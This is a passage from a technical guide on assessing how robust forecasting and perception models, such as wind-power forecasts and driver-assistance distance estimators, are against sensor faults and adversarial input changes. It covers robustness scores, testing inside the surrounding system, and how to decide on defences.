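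Both studies concern image classifiers, and the wind experiment cannot show whether larger inputs make regression models more vulnerable, because its two models differ in more than input size. The farm model also read 12 hours of measured power, which the attack did not alter, while the attack could alter every input to the map model. Each farm network had about 16 months of training data, and each map network had about five. Adversarial training also removed most of the map model's vulnerability without removing any of its inputs, so a large input alone does not make a model vulnerable.

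Three experiments would separate these explanations:

- Train the map model on coarser maps and attack each version with the same 0.5 m/s. Averaging blocks of 5 by 5 cells would reduce each map from 8,500 values to 340. If input size is the cause, the attacked error should fall as the maps get coarser.
- Keep the existing map model, but make the attack shift all 25 cells in a block by the same amount. This needs no retraining. If the damage stays large, the attacker did not need 8,500 separate choices per map.
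- Attack the farm model's power measurements along with its wind speeds. If the error rises sharply, the untouched measurements were protecting it.

Until someone runs such experiments, a large input is a good reason to test a model thoroughly, but a small one doesn't justify skipping the test.

### Three robustness scores

The errors in the table do not measure how close the manipulated forecast came to the one the attacker wanted. Heinrich and colleagues therefore designed three scores that run from 0 (very vulnerable) to 1 (very robust).

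The performance robustness score (PRS) compares the error with and without the attack:

PRS = min( 1, exp(1 − attacked error / clean error) )

The deformation robustness score (DRS) measures how far the attack moved the forecast towards the attacker's target:

DRS = min( 1, exp(1 − clean forecast's distance from target / attacked forecast's distance from target) )

The total adversarial robustness score (TARS) combines the two:

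TARS = (1 + β²) × PRS × DRS / (β² × PRS + DRS)

All errors and distances are RMSEs over the hours of one forecast, and a tiny constant in each denominator prevents division by zero. The tester chooses β. At β = 1, the TARS is the harmonic mean of the other two scores, and a larger β gives the DRS more weight.

Suppose the true output in one hour is 40% of capacity and the clean forecast is 44%. The attacker wants a forecast of 64% and gets 48%. The attack has increased the forecast error from 4 to 8 percentage points and reduced the distance from the attacker's target from 20 to 16.

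- PRS = exp(1 − 8/4) = exp(−1) = 0.37
- DRS = exp(1 − 20/16) = exp(−0.25) = 0.78
- TARS = 2 × 0.37 × 0.78 / (0.37 + 0.78) = 0.50

An ordinary average of 0.37 and 0.78 would be 0.57. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower score, so a model needs both a high PRS and a high DRS to get a high TARS.

The next table shows the average TARS for each of the attacker's goals, with β = 1.

| Attacker's goal | Farm, ordinary | Farm, adversarial | Map, ordinary | Map, adversarial |
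|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Falling | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Constant | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| Zigzag | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Range 0 to 25% | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Range 25 to 50% | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| Range 50 to 75% | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| Range 75 to 100% | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.66 |

With ordinary training, the attacker could make the map model produce almost any pattern, including the zigzag, which weather could not plausibly cause. Adversarial training helped against every goal, although the researchers had trained only on untargeted attacks. The range from 25% to 50% remained the weakest point, with a TARS of 0.46. The average over the four ranges is 0.60, so reporting only the average would hide this weakness. The researchers recommend analyzing which goals a real attacker might have, then calculating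 the TARS separately for each.

When an attack tries to push a forecast into a target range, the DRS counts only how far the forecast lies outside that range. If the clean forecast is already inside, that distance is zero and the DRS is 1, whatever the attack does. The ordinary map model had a DRS of 0.59 for the lowest range but between 0.04 and 0.18 for the others, probably because many forecasts for Germany were already below 25% of capacity. A tester should leave forecasts that start inside the target range out of the DRS and judge them by their error alone.

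Heinrich and Scholz later applied all three scores outside regression, to networks that identify birds from recordings, in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025).

### Scores relative to the clean error

The PRS depends on the ratio between attacked and clean error, so a very accurate model can score low even when its attacked error is small. After adversarial training, the map model had a slightly lower PRS than the farm model (0.82 against 0.84), but its attacked error was about half as large (7.77% against 14.99%).

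Those two models do different jobs, so nobody has to choose between them. The same problem can affect a real choice, however. In their study of time-series foundation models, Zhang and colleagues used a similar measure, the relative error deviation (RED). For untargeted attacks it is

RED = (attacked error − clean error) / clean error

On the data for daily births in the United States, TimesFM was probably more accurate than TabPFN-TS under the black-box attack SimBA, even though its higher RED (3.16 versus 2.50) makes it look more fragile. Its clean error was about 2% of the average value, compared with 10% for TabPFN-TS, so the REDs imply errors under attack of roughly 8% and 35%. TimesFM was probably about as accurate under attack as TabPFN-TS was without one.

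Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that RED can overstate an attack's effect when the clean error is very low, so they also plot the absolute error for a range of budgets. The degradation ratio in SensorFault-Bench has the same weakness.

RED and the PRS contain nearly the same information. If an attack raises the error and both measures use the same kind of error, PRS = exp(−RED). They differ mainly at the extremes. When the error grows eightfold, the PRS is 0.0009, and when it grows sixteenfold, the PRS is 0.0000003. Both appear as 0.00 in a table with two decimals. The corresponding RED values are 7 and 15, so the difference stays visible, but a few very large values can dominate the average RED.

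For targeted attacks, RED is the share of the distance to the target that the attack closed. Closing half the distance gives a RED of 0.5 and a DRS of 0.37. If the attack pushes the forecast away from the target, RED becomes negative while DRS stays at 1, so RED is more useful for noticing that the attack itself has gone wrong.

### Averages of scores

Heinrich and colleagues calculated the scores for each forecast and then averaged them. A reader who calculates the PRS from the average errors instead gets different numbers:

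| Model | Published PRS under PGD | PRS from the average errors |
|---|---|---|
| Farm, ordinary | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Farm, adversarial | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Map, ordinary | 0.05 | 0.0004 |
| Map, adversarial | 0.82 | 0.78 |

Both methods are valid, but the assessment has to state which one it uses. The difference between their results can be positive or negative, as two invented models with two forecasts each show. The last column uses the plain average of the errors to keep the arithmetic simple.

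| Model | First forecast, clean and attacked error | Second forecast, clean and attacked error | Average PRS | PRS from the average errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 5 | 9 and 9 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| B | 5 and 5 | 5 and 45 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

The average PRS is almost the same for both models, even though model A is never more than 9 points off and model B is once 45 points off. A PRS close to 0 cannot fall much further, however large the error becomes. Forecasts with a tiny clean error also pull the average down even when the attack does no real harm. The map model's average PRS under noise was 0.93 although its RMSE did not rise, probably because some very accurate forecasts became slightly less accurate.

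Averaging affects the TARS too. For the ordinary map model and the lowest range, the average PRS was 0.12 and the average DRS was 0.59. The harmonic mean of those figures is 0.20, but the published TARS is 0.10. The average TARS cannot exceed the TARS of the averages, and it is lower when some forecasts have a low PRS and others have a low DRS.

The spread of scores is often more informative than the average. For the ordinary map model under targeted attacks, at least three quarters of the forecasts had a TARS below 0.0000005 for every pattern. After adversarial training, at least three quarters scored above 0.55, but the attack still succeeded on some forecasts, and those matter most in a safety assessment.

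### Scores and the acceptance limit

Heinrich and colleagues call the farm model fairly robust, with TARS scores of 0.78 or more, and the ordinary map model very vulnerable, with scores of 0.10 or less. These descriptions are reasonable for such extreme results, but they do not propose a pass mark, and no fixed value could serve as one.

The invented two-mast model from the section on computed attacks shows why. Its clean forecast was 43, the true output was 40, and the attacker aimed for 35. Suppose again that the grid operator can handle a forecast up to 5 points too low. After two steps, the attack had lowered the forecast to 35.56, which is 4.44 points too low and within the operator's limit. The TARS is only 0.000003 because the forecast is so close to the attacker's target. After three steps, the forecast had overshot the target to 33.75, which is 6.25 points too low and breaks the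 limit. Because this forecast is further from the target, the TARS rises to 0.009, a more robust score for a more dangerous forecast.

The direct approach is to compare the model's error on attacked inputs with the acceptance limit. Yu and colleagues describe this error as the most basic way to evaluate robustness.

If the limit for the wind models is an RMSE of 15% of capacity under attack, the ordinary farm model fails with 15.30% and the adversarially trained one passes with 14.99%. That pass is very weak because 14.99% is an average over ten farms, some of which are probably above 15%. Both versions of the farm model would fail a 10% limit even without an attack, but their PRS values of 0.79 and 0.84 don't show this. The adversarially trained map model would meet either limit on average.

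### What a results table should show

The next table shows a possible layout, using an invented forecast tested on 4,000 hours with an acceptance limit of 20 points in any hour.

| Test | RMSE | 99th percentile of error | Largest error | Hours over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 5.0 | 13 | 18 | 0 |
| Sensor noise | 5.1 | 13 | 19 | 0 |
| Six-hour gaps in the data | 6.0 | 20 | 46 | 40 |
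| PGD, upwards | 7.8 | 18 | 24 | 10 |
| PGD, downwards | 6.4 | 16 | 22 | 3 |
| PGD, rising pattern | 7.1 | 17 | 23 | 8 |
| Worst attack for each hour | 9.6 | 18 | 24 | 13 |

All errors are absolute, in percentage points of capacity, so readers can compare them directly with the limit. The 99th percentile is the error that only 1% of hours exceed. It is less sensitive to a single outlier than the largest error is, but a limit that applies to every hour requires both measures. The number of hours over the limit shows how often the model fails.

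The gaps in the data raise the RMSE less than any of the attacks do. A PRS calculated from the RMSE would be 0.82 for the gaps and 0.57 for the upward attack. Yet the gaps cause the largest error and push the most hours over the limit, because they severely degrade the forecast in a few hours and don't affect the rest.

The last row uses the most harmful attack for each hour, since a real attacker can choose. Thirteen hours exceed the limit, more than under any single attack. Averaging over attacks would instead make the model look safer, because weak attacks would dilute the effect of strong ones. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) proposes a combined score for classifiers in two versions, an average over all attack methods and a pessimistic one based on the greatest threat. Only the pessimistic version is relevant to a limit that must hold under attack.

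Scoring by the average or the worst case can also change which training method looks best. Windmann and colleagues found that, on the air pollution data in SensorFault-Bench, training on randomly altered inputs did best on the largest degradation ratio but slightly worsened the mean corruption error, an average over the faults. PGD training improved both measures.

The assessment should repeat the table for each budget in the sweep, or plot the worst error and the number of hours over the limit against the budget. It should also give separate results for each part of the output range that has its own limit, and state any proved bound next to the errors under attack. A TARS or DRS for each target is also useful if someone might try to steer the forecast, as long as the absolute errors appear beside it.

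Finally, the tester should keep every altered input, the forecast it produced and the true value. If the grid operator later reduces its reserves and the limit drops from 20 points to 15, anyone can recount the hours over the limit without running the attacks again.

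## Testing the model inside the system that uses it

The tester also has to run the model inside the system that uses it, because the rest of the system affects whether an error in the model's output causes harm. The error does no harm until something acts on it. A filter may smooth it away, a limit may block the resulting command, or a person may notice the error. Feedback can also make the error worse. For example, a car that brakes too late ends up closer to the vehicle ahead, where its camera model may be less accurate.

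*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes such a system as a loop of physical equipment, its controller, and a learned model that interprets sensor data. The paper defines safety as the whole system avoiding a set of unsafe states. A tester can work back from those states to the error that would cause them.

### A larger error can do less damage

In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, Kortmann and Cramer (2026) examined how attacks on price forecasts affect factories' electricity bills. Their neural network predicts the next day's hourly electricity prices in Germany, and a scheduling program uses these forecasts to move production to the cheap hours. They compared an untargeted attack with a "mirror" attack, which flips the price forecast around the day's average so that expensive hours look cheap.

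The untargeted attack caused two to three times as much forecast error as the mirror attack, but the mirror attack cost much more money. For example, a factory might have to run during one of three hours, with prices of 40, 80 and 60 euros. An attack that adds 100 euros to every forecast price leaves the first hour the cheapest, so the factory still chooses it. An attack that swaps the first two forecast prices causes a smaller error but makes the factory run in the most expensive hour.

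The table shows the mirror attack's effect on four simulated electrolysis plants in November 2024. The attack sizes are in standard deviations of the inputs.

| Plant | Saving from flexible scheduling, no attack | Extra cost, attack size 0.1 | Extra cost, attack size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
| Chlor-alkali | €9,000 | €600 | €8,000 |
| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
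| Hydrogen | €896,000 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

With an attack size of 0.1, every plant kept more than 90% of its saving. At 0.5, the aluminium plant would have done better to run at a constant rate. Kortmann and Cramer consider 0.1 the largest attack that a person might overlook, but nobody may be checking the feeds if a scheduler reads them automatically. For a generic flexible process, the 0.5 attack eliminated roughly the whole saving in winter but not in summer, when solar power shapes the daily price pattern.

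### The same error in two operating states

Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, studied a program that plans how to reconnect customers in stages after a power failure, based on forecasts of their demand. A bad plan can prolong the blackout. The researchers altered a few of the weather values behind the forecasts, let the program make its plan, and checked whether the plan would work with the true demand.

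In one section of a simulated network, the first-stage forecast was 648 kW and the true demand was 669 kW. The generators covered the 21 kW gap. In the second stage, the forecast was 2,822 kW and the true demand was 2,844 kW, a gap of 22 kW, and the restoration failed. From that stage on, the simulation limits how quickly the generators that balance the grid can change their output. The harmless error was 3.1% of demand and the damaging one 0.8%, so an acceptance limit based on relative error would have rated the harmless error as worse.

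Altering four weather values made the second stage fail and left 81% of one section's demand without power. Another section was unharmed. In practice, operators who noticed the problem might reconnect fewer customers at once, so 81% is probably pessimistic.

A braking example shows how to calculate the limit for each state. Suppose a car brakes when the reported distance to the vehicle ahead, divided by the closing speed w, falls below 2 seconds. The vehicle ahead holds its speed, and the distance model reads e metres too long. When braking starts, the true distance is 2w − e. The car needs w²/(2a) metres to match speeds, where a is its deceleration, so

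largest tolerable e = 2w − w²/(2a)

The table uses a deceleration of 8 m/s² on a dry road and 4 m/s² on a wet one.

| Closing speed (m/s) | Road | Largest tolerable error (m) | Result of a 10 m error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Dry | 8.4 | Collision at 5 m/s |
| 10 | Dry | 13.8 | Avoids a collision by 3.8 m |
| 10 | Wet | 7.5 | Collision at 4.5 m/s |
| 15 | Dry | 15.9 | Avoids a collision by 5.9 m |
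| 15 | Wet | 1.9 | Collision at 8.1 m/s |
| 20 | Wet | −10 | Collision at 12.6 m/s |

At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the same 10 m error causes a collision on a wet road but not on a dry one. It also causes a collision at 5 m/s on a dry road, because the car would start braking at a reported 10 m, when the true distance is already zero. Testing only at high speed would miss this collision. The negative limit in the last row means the car would crash even with a perfect distance reading, so a more accurate model would not help until the braking rule changes.

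### Working back to the acceptance limit

Most systems are too complicated for a formula, but a tester can find the limit by experiment:

1. List the unacceptable outcomes in the system's own terms, such as a collision, a power cut or a monthly cost.
2. List the operating states, including rare ones such as icy roads or a grid with little reserve power.
3. Run the full chain, or a simulator of it, with correct values in place of the model's output. Use the real software for filters, limits and alarms. Any failure here comes from the rest of the system.
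4. Add an error to the correct values and increase it until an unacceptable outcome occurs. Repeat this in both directions, with different patterns and durations, in every state.
5. Set the acceptance limit below the smallest error that caused harm, or set a separate limit for each state.
6. Connect the finished model, and run it on clean inputs and on the faulted and attacked inputs from the earlier tests.

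The first five steps don't need the model, so the tester can do them while writing the test plan. The sixth step checks the limit, because a real attack may produce a pattern of errors that nobody thought to inject.

Replaying recorded inputs works when the model's output doesn't affect its later inputs. A wind forecast, for example, doesn't change the weather. In a car, however, one false reading changes the braking and therefore every later camera image. The simulator then has to generate new images as the car moves, and the tester has to recompute the attack at each step.

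Mathematical analysis can sometimes replace part of the simulation. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models the errors of a perception system instead of the system itself. It treats missed detections and measurement noise as random processes and establishes stability for a class of automated vehicles. This approach suits accidental errors better than attacks.

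### Brief, intermittent and lasting errors

How long an error lasts can matter as much as its size. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) tested a rule that allows emergency braking only after an obstacle appears in at least three consecutive frames. The rule filters out false obstacles that last one or two frames, but longer-lasting ones can still trigger braking.

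Models that use past inputs can keep producing errors after bad data stops arriving. In *False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things* (2019), false sensor data raised a model's estimate of how long an aircraft engine would last. The attack ran for 20 operating cycles, but its effect took more than 45 cycles to disappear. Engineers planning maintenance during that time might have put off urgent work.

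In *ARB4WM* (June 2026), Zhang, Tan and colleagues measured how timing affects controllers built on learned world models. Such a controller keeps an internal summary of its situation, updates it with each camera image, and has learned to predict how the situation will develop. The benchmark covers four controllers from the Dreamer family and 20 simulated tasks, such as pressing a button with a robot arm or balancing a pole. The researchers ran each test 20 times.

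The white-box attacks altered the camera images with one of five aims: to change the controller's actions, make them more random, lower its estimate of how well the task is going, distort its memory, or make that memory conflict with its predictions. The score averages task performance over several perturbation budgets, with a maximum of 1. On the robot arm tasks, the most robust controller, R2-Dreamer, scored 0.87 under random noise and between 0.47 and 0.65 under the attacks. On the other tasks, it scored 0.82 under noise and between 0.35 and 0.42 under attack. Lowering the controller's estimate of its progress was the most damaging attack in 32 of the 80 combinations of controller and task, while targeting the actions directly was the most damaging in only 12.

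The next table shows how timing changed the scores of two controllers on four tasks, averaged over the five attacks.

| Altered images | R2-Dreamer | Dreamer-InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| First half of the task | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Second half of the task | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Every second image | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Every fourth image | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Every sixth image | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| All, random noise only | 0.91 | 0.87 |

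Attacking every fourth image did less harm than constant random noise. Zhang and colleagues explain that enough clean images between attacks correct the controller's memory. They also attribute the greater harm of early attacks to errors that stay in memory. That is plausible, but a simulated walker that has fallen also has to get up, so some of the lasting damage may be physical. Clearing the controller's memory when the attack stops would help separate the two causes.

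A system test should vary when an error starts, how long it lasts and how often it recurs. It should also continue after the inputs return to normal, until the system has recovered or failed.

### From distance errors to crashes

OpenPilot is an open-source driver assistance system that estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead from camera images. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered the part of the image showing that vehicle. When the vehicle was within 20 m, random noise changed the estimate by 0.30 m on average, a single-step gradient attack by 18.34 m, and Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, by 34.45 m. Beyond 20 m, Auto-PGD changed the estimate by about 8 m.

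They also tested defences. The table shows average errors in metres, measured from the model's estimate on clean input. A negative error means the vehicle ahead seemed closer than in that estimate.

| Defence | Auto-PGD, 0 to 20 m | Auto-PGD, 60 to 80 m | Random noise, 60 to 80 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.45 | 8.49 | 0.14 |
| Blurring the image | 25.57 | 2.20 | −1.89 |
| Random resizing and padding | 5.04 | −21.25 | −24.18 |
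| Adversarial training on mixed attacks | 5.84 | 1.47 | −43.04 |
| Image repair with a diffusion model | 4.98 | −3.77 | −5.27 |

Three defences cut the close-range error to between 5 and 6 m. In the invented braking example, that would be tolerable at 10 m/s on a wet road but not at 15 m/s. Adversarial training also made distant vehicles seem about 43 m too close under noise alone, which could make a car brake hard for no reason. The diffusion model takes 1 to 2 seconds per image, and a car at 50 mph travels 22 to 45 m in that time. The error figures are signed averages, so errors in opposite directions cancel and individual errors may be larger.

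The attacks ranked differently on a separate model that detects stop signs. That model found 63% of the signs under random noise and 89% under Auto-PGD. The worst attack on one part of a system may therefore not be the worst on another.

In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran OpenPilot in a driving simulator and added errors directly to its outputs. They made the vehicle ahead seem 10 to 38 m further away, disturbed the steering, or did both. Without other protections, every attacked run ended in an accident. However, 12 of 120 runs without an attack also ended in accidents, 10 of them when the vehicle ahead braked suddenly to a stop.

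### Protections that fail together

The simulated car had three kinds of protection: a driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds, software that limits acceleration and braking commands, and automatic emergency braking. The table shows the percentage of accidents they prevented.

| Protections | Distance attack | Steering attack | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 40 | 48 | 69 |
| Driver and command limits | 45 | 46 | 38 |
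| Emergency braking on attacked data | 19 | 40 | 26 |
| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 100 | 41 | 42 |
| All three, braking on attacked data | 51 | 47 | 50 |
| All three, braking with its own sensor | 100 | 53 | 52 |

Emergency braking prevented every accident in the distance attack when it had its own sensor, but only 19% of them when it used the attacked distance. Counting it as a separate protection in a safety case would then mean counting the same distance reading twice. The driver is not fully independent either. With all three protections active, the driver braked in 93% of runs when emergency braking had its own sensor and in 43% when it didn't, probably because the collision warning relies on the same data.

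Multiplying the failure rates of safeguards can also overstate their combined protection. In the steering attack, the driver and command limits together failed in 54% of runs, and emergency braking with its own sensor failed in 59%. If those failures were unrelated, both would fail in 32% of runs and the combination would prevent 68% of accidents, but it prevented 53%.

Protections can interfere with each other. Under the combined attack, the driver alone did better than all three protections together. Chen and colleagues attribute this to emergency braking, which overrides the driver. But the driver with command limits and no emergency braking did even worse than all three together, so the limits may be the problem. The simulated driver follows fixed rules, and real drivers may behave differently.

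To avoid counting the same protection twice, the tester should take the attackers in the input inventory one at a time, disable or feed false data to every protection that attacker can reach, and measure the outcome with the protections that remain. Two wind forecasts from different companies, for example, count as one protection if both start from the same public weather data.

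## Deciding whether to add defences

Once testers know how far faults and attacks can push the model's error, and what that error does to the surrounding system, the people responsible for the system must decide whether to add defences. Heinrich and colleagues advise adding them where vulnerability is high, but vulnerability alone is a poor guide, because the system may tolerate a vulnerable model's errors or have a limit so strict that even a fairly robust model exceeds it.

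### The decision procedure

It saves work to answer these questions in order, because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary:

1. Does the model meet the acceptance limit on clean inputs? If it doesn't, it needs more development before anyone considers defences.
2. Does any fault or attack within the budget push the error past the limit? A "no" counts only if the attacks passed the checks on their strength or a proved bound confirms it.
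3. Could that change plausibly happen? For an attack, the input inventory should show someone with access and a motive. For a fault, the plant's records should contain it, or its engineers should be unable to rule it out.
4. Does the surrounding system absorb the error? Only protections that the same attacker or fault cannot disable count here.
5. Can a defence bring the error back within the limit, on clean and faulty inputs as well as attacked ones?
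6. If no defence can, does the harm occur only in operating states that the operator can reliably recognise?

| Finding | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Nothing plausible pushes the error past the limit | Accept |
| Something plausible does, but the system absorbs the error | Accept, on condition that the absorbing protection stays in place |
| The error causes harm, and a defence removes the problem | Defend, then retest |
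| The harm remains, but only in states the operator can recognise | Restrict use to the other states |
| The harm remains, and the operator cannot predict when | Do not deploy |

The invented wind forecast from the scoring section had an error limit of 20 points. Six-hour gaps in the data caused errors of up to 46 points, and attacks caused errors of up to 24. Suppose the system test showed that the grid runs short of power at an error of 30 points on most days, but at 22 points on winter evenings. Gaps are a known fault and cause harm, so the operator has to defend against them, perhaps with a second data supplier. The attacks cause harm only on winter evenings. If no affordable defence stops them, the operator can switch to an unrelated forecast at those times. At other times the grid can absorb the errors from attacks, and the assessment should record this as an exception to the 20-point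 limit, with the reason.

The third question is the easiest to answer carelessly, because few operators have seen an attack on a model's inputs. If attacks occur at random, ten years without one is still consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with an average of one every three or four years. Undetected attacks would also be missing from the records. A history without recorded attacks is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low, and whether someone has the access and motive to attack matters more.

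### Break-even arithmetic

Defences that retrain the model usually raise its clean error, and the operator pays for that in every hour, attacked or not. Let C and A be the clean and attacked errors of the ordinary model, C′ and A′ those of the defended model, and p the share of forecasts that someone attacks. The defended model has the lower average error if

(1 − p) · C′ + p · A′ < (1 − p) · C + p · A

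When the defence raises the clean error and lowers the attacked error, this holds for any p above

p* = (C′ − C) / [ (C′ − C) + (A − A′) ]

We calculated the break-even shares in the table from the errors published by Heinrich and colleagues and by Wong and colleagues. All errors are in percent, and each pair gives the ordinary model first.

| Model and defence | Clean error | Attacked error | Break-even share |
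|---|---|---|---|
| Wind map model (CNN), adversarial training | 5.24 / 6.22 | 46.18 / 7.77 | 2.5% |
| Wind farm model (LSTM), adversarial training | 12.90 / 13.24 | 15.30 / 14.99 | 52% |
| Fuel sensor, provably robust training | 6.61 / 10.78 | 43.88 / 16.40 | 13% |
| Fuel sensor, robust for large quantities | 6.61 / 6.53 | 43.88 / 34.26 | None; better at any share |

For the map model, adversarial training makes results 0.98 points worse in an ordinary hour and 38.41 points better in an attacked one, so it improves results overall if attacks occur in more than about 220 hours a year. For the farm model, attacks would have to occur in more than half of all hours, which someone would very likely notice.

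For the fuel sensor, the provably robust model is the worse choice on average if the engine only ever meets random noise, with an error of 10.89% against 8.76% for the ordinary model. The version aimed at large fuel quantities beats the ordinary model on both overall averages, but part of that gain comes from small quantities. Between 60% and 80% of the maximum quantity, this version's clean error is higher than the ordinary model's (3.24% against 2.87%) and its attacked error is lower (11.76% against 19.39%). The break-even share of attacked inputs in that range is therefore 4.6%.

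### Why the average can mislead

The calculation assumes that an error of 40 points does twice the harm of an error of 20. If harm grows with the square of the error, the same formula applied to squared errors gives a break-even share of about 0.5% for the map model, or 47 hours a year. The farm model's share falls only slightly, from 52% to 49%.

The break-even share changes again if we count hours over an acceptance limit. Suppose the limit is 15 points and the map model's errors follow a normal distribution around zero. On clean inputs, the ordinary model would exceed the limit in about 37 hours a year and the defended model in about 139, so the defence would add about 100 hours over the limit in a year without attacks. Under attack, the defended model would exceed the limit in about 5% of hours. If the ordinary model exceeded it in every attacked hour, the break-even share would be 1.2%.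 This count does not reflect the size of the errors over the limit, which would be much larger on the ordinary model.

Attackers also choose when to attack. A single day is 0.3% of the year, far below the 2.5% in the table, but one day of false forecasts during a storm could do more damage than a year of slightly less accurate ones. Comparing costs directly is often clearer. Suppose the defence's extra clean error costs €300,000 a year in reserve power, and a successful attack would cause a power cut costing €50 million. A defence that would stop such an attack pays for itself if the chance of one is above 0.6% a year. Nobody can estimate that chance precisely, but the people responsible can judge whether it is nearer to 0.01% or 5%.

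The break-even share is therefore useful for ruling out a retraining defence that brings very little benefit, as with the farm model. A low share is a reason to consider a defence, but a harmful breach of the acceptance limit should lead to action whatever the share.

### The defences and the results that point to them

| Defence | What it does | Main cost | Test result that points to it |
|---|---|---|---|
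| Securing the feed | Stops outsiders from changing data on the way | Work for the supplier as well as the operator | Attacks break the limit, and the inventory shows an open path |
| Independent sources | Limits what one false source can do | A second or third supplier or sensor | One supplier or sensor can break the limit alone |
| Plausibility checks | Reject impossible or inconsistent data | False alarms in unusual conditions | Spikes, stuck values or replayed data break the limit |
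| Fewer or simpler inputs | Leaves an attacker fewer values to change | Possibly accuracy | The attacked error falls when inputs are coarser |
| Adversarial training | Makes the model less sensitive to computed changes | Usually clean error, and longer training | Computed attacks break the limit but noise of the same size does not |
| Provably robust training | Minimises a proved bound on the error | Often more clean error; practical mainly for small networks | Attacks stay within the limit, but the bound does not |
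| Smoothing | Averages predictions over noisy copies of the input | Computing time, sometimes clean error | The output jumps between nearly identical inputs |
| Monitoring with a fallback | Detects trouble and switches to a backup | False alarms, and a backup to maintain | Harmful errors are rare, detectable and leave time to react |

### Defences on the input path

Defences on the input path are worth considering first, because they protect every model that uses the data and need not affect the models' accuracy. A digital signature, for example, lets the operator check that a file came from the weather service and that nobody altered it afterwards. It does not protect against a supplier who signs false data or against a sensor that drifts.

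Independent sources fill part of that gap. If three unrelated forecasts put the wind at 8, 8.5 and 15 m/s, their median is 8.5 m/s. An attacker who controls only one of the three cannot push the median outside the range of the other two. This works only if the sources are separate. *Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques* (Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos, 2026) describes early work from GuardAI, an EU project on AI in vehicles and drones. One GuardAI method falls back on an infrared camera when the colour camera is unreliable, which gives the system a second physical measurement. Another compares the objects that two networks find in a scene. If both networks read the same image, someone who alters it may be able to fool them in the same way.

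Plausibility checks mainly stop crude tampering and gross faults, because their limits must allow for extreme weather. Statistical detectors can be stricter, but the one in the GenCast study would have caught at most about 3% of the attacks.

Heinrich and colleagues suggest reducing the number of inputs by forecasting individual wind farms with the robust kind of model and scaling the results up to a region. They leave open whether this would be as accurate as a forecast from weather maps. The farm model's error without an attack was 12.9% of capacity, but errors at different farms partly cancel. If the errors at ten equal farms were unrelated, the error of their total would be about 4% of their combined capacity. Farms share weather, so the real figure would be higher. An attacker with access to the common weather feed could also push all the farms' forecasts in the same direction, and those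 errors would not cancel.

Another option is to choose a different type of model, which takes little effort early in development. Among the 21 forecasting models that Zhao and colleagues tested with structured faults, those that were more accurate on clean data tended to be less robust (rank correlation −0.54). The third most accurate model, iTransformer, was the least robust. Three older designs, TCN, LSTM and GRU, were the most robust, although they ranked only between 12th and 16th on clean data. The robustness ranking uses the median relative rise in error, so an operator should compare the candidates' absolute errors before switching.

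### Defences that retrain the model

Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training. The wind study used 100-step attacks, which added roughly 100 gradient calculations for each one that updated the network.

Training on attacked inputs doesn't always make the model less accurate. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, Anand and Pappas trained forecasters normally and then trained them further on attacked inputs. After the further training, error on unaltered inputs fell from 48.2 to 46.4 kW for one customer's electricity use, from 10.6 to 7.4 for river flow and from 379 to 366 for daily births, but rose slightly for road traffic. Anand and Pappas attribute the electricity result to reduced overfitting. The 31% improvement on river flow suggests that the original model had not finished learning, in which case more training on clean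 data might have helped too. A developer who sees such a gain should compare the defended model with one given the same amount of extra training on clean data.

Provably robust training suits small networks whose specification must be guaranteed. If the acceptance limit is strict in only part of the output range, the developer can reduce the drawbacks by applying the training mainly there, as Wong and colleagues did. Retraining against attacks does not always help with sensor faults, as Windmann and colleagues found on road traffic data.

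### Smoothing

Smoothing runs the model on N noisy copies of the input and averages the results:

g(x) = (1/N) · Σ f(x + εᵢ)

Here each εᵢ is a fresh random perturbation. The method removes sensitivity that changes sharply between neighbouring inputs, because the average covers many of them, but it does not reduce steady sensitivity. For example, the two-mast model from the section on computed attacks is v₁² − 3v₂. With independent noise of 0.5 m/s on both wind speeds, averaging over many copies gives v₁² − 3v₂ + 0.25, which raises every forecast by 0.25 points. An attack of the same size still moves the forecast by 9.75 points.

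In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) tested smoothing on models that predict where another vehicle will go from its recent movement. They used 20 noisy copies per prediction and ran PGD attacks on the vehicle's past movements. The table shows average errors in metres on data from German roundabouts, with attacks that could shift the vehicle's path by up to 0.25 m. The smoothed models in the table add noise to the vehicle's control inputs, such as its acceleration.

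| Model | Smoothing | Clean error | Attacked error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | None | 0.12 | 4.99 |
| Trajectron++ | Weak noise, after training | 0.53 | 2.82 |
| Trajectron++ | Strong noise, after training | 0.79 | 10.60 |
| Trajectron++ | Weak noise, during training too | 0.38 | 0.49 |
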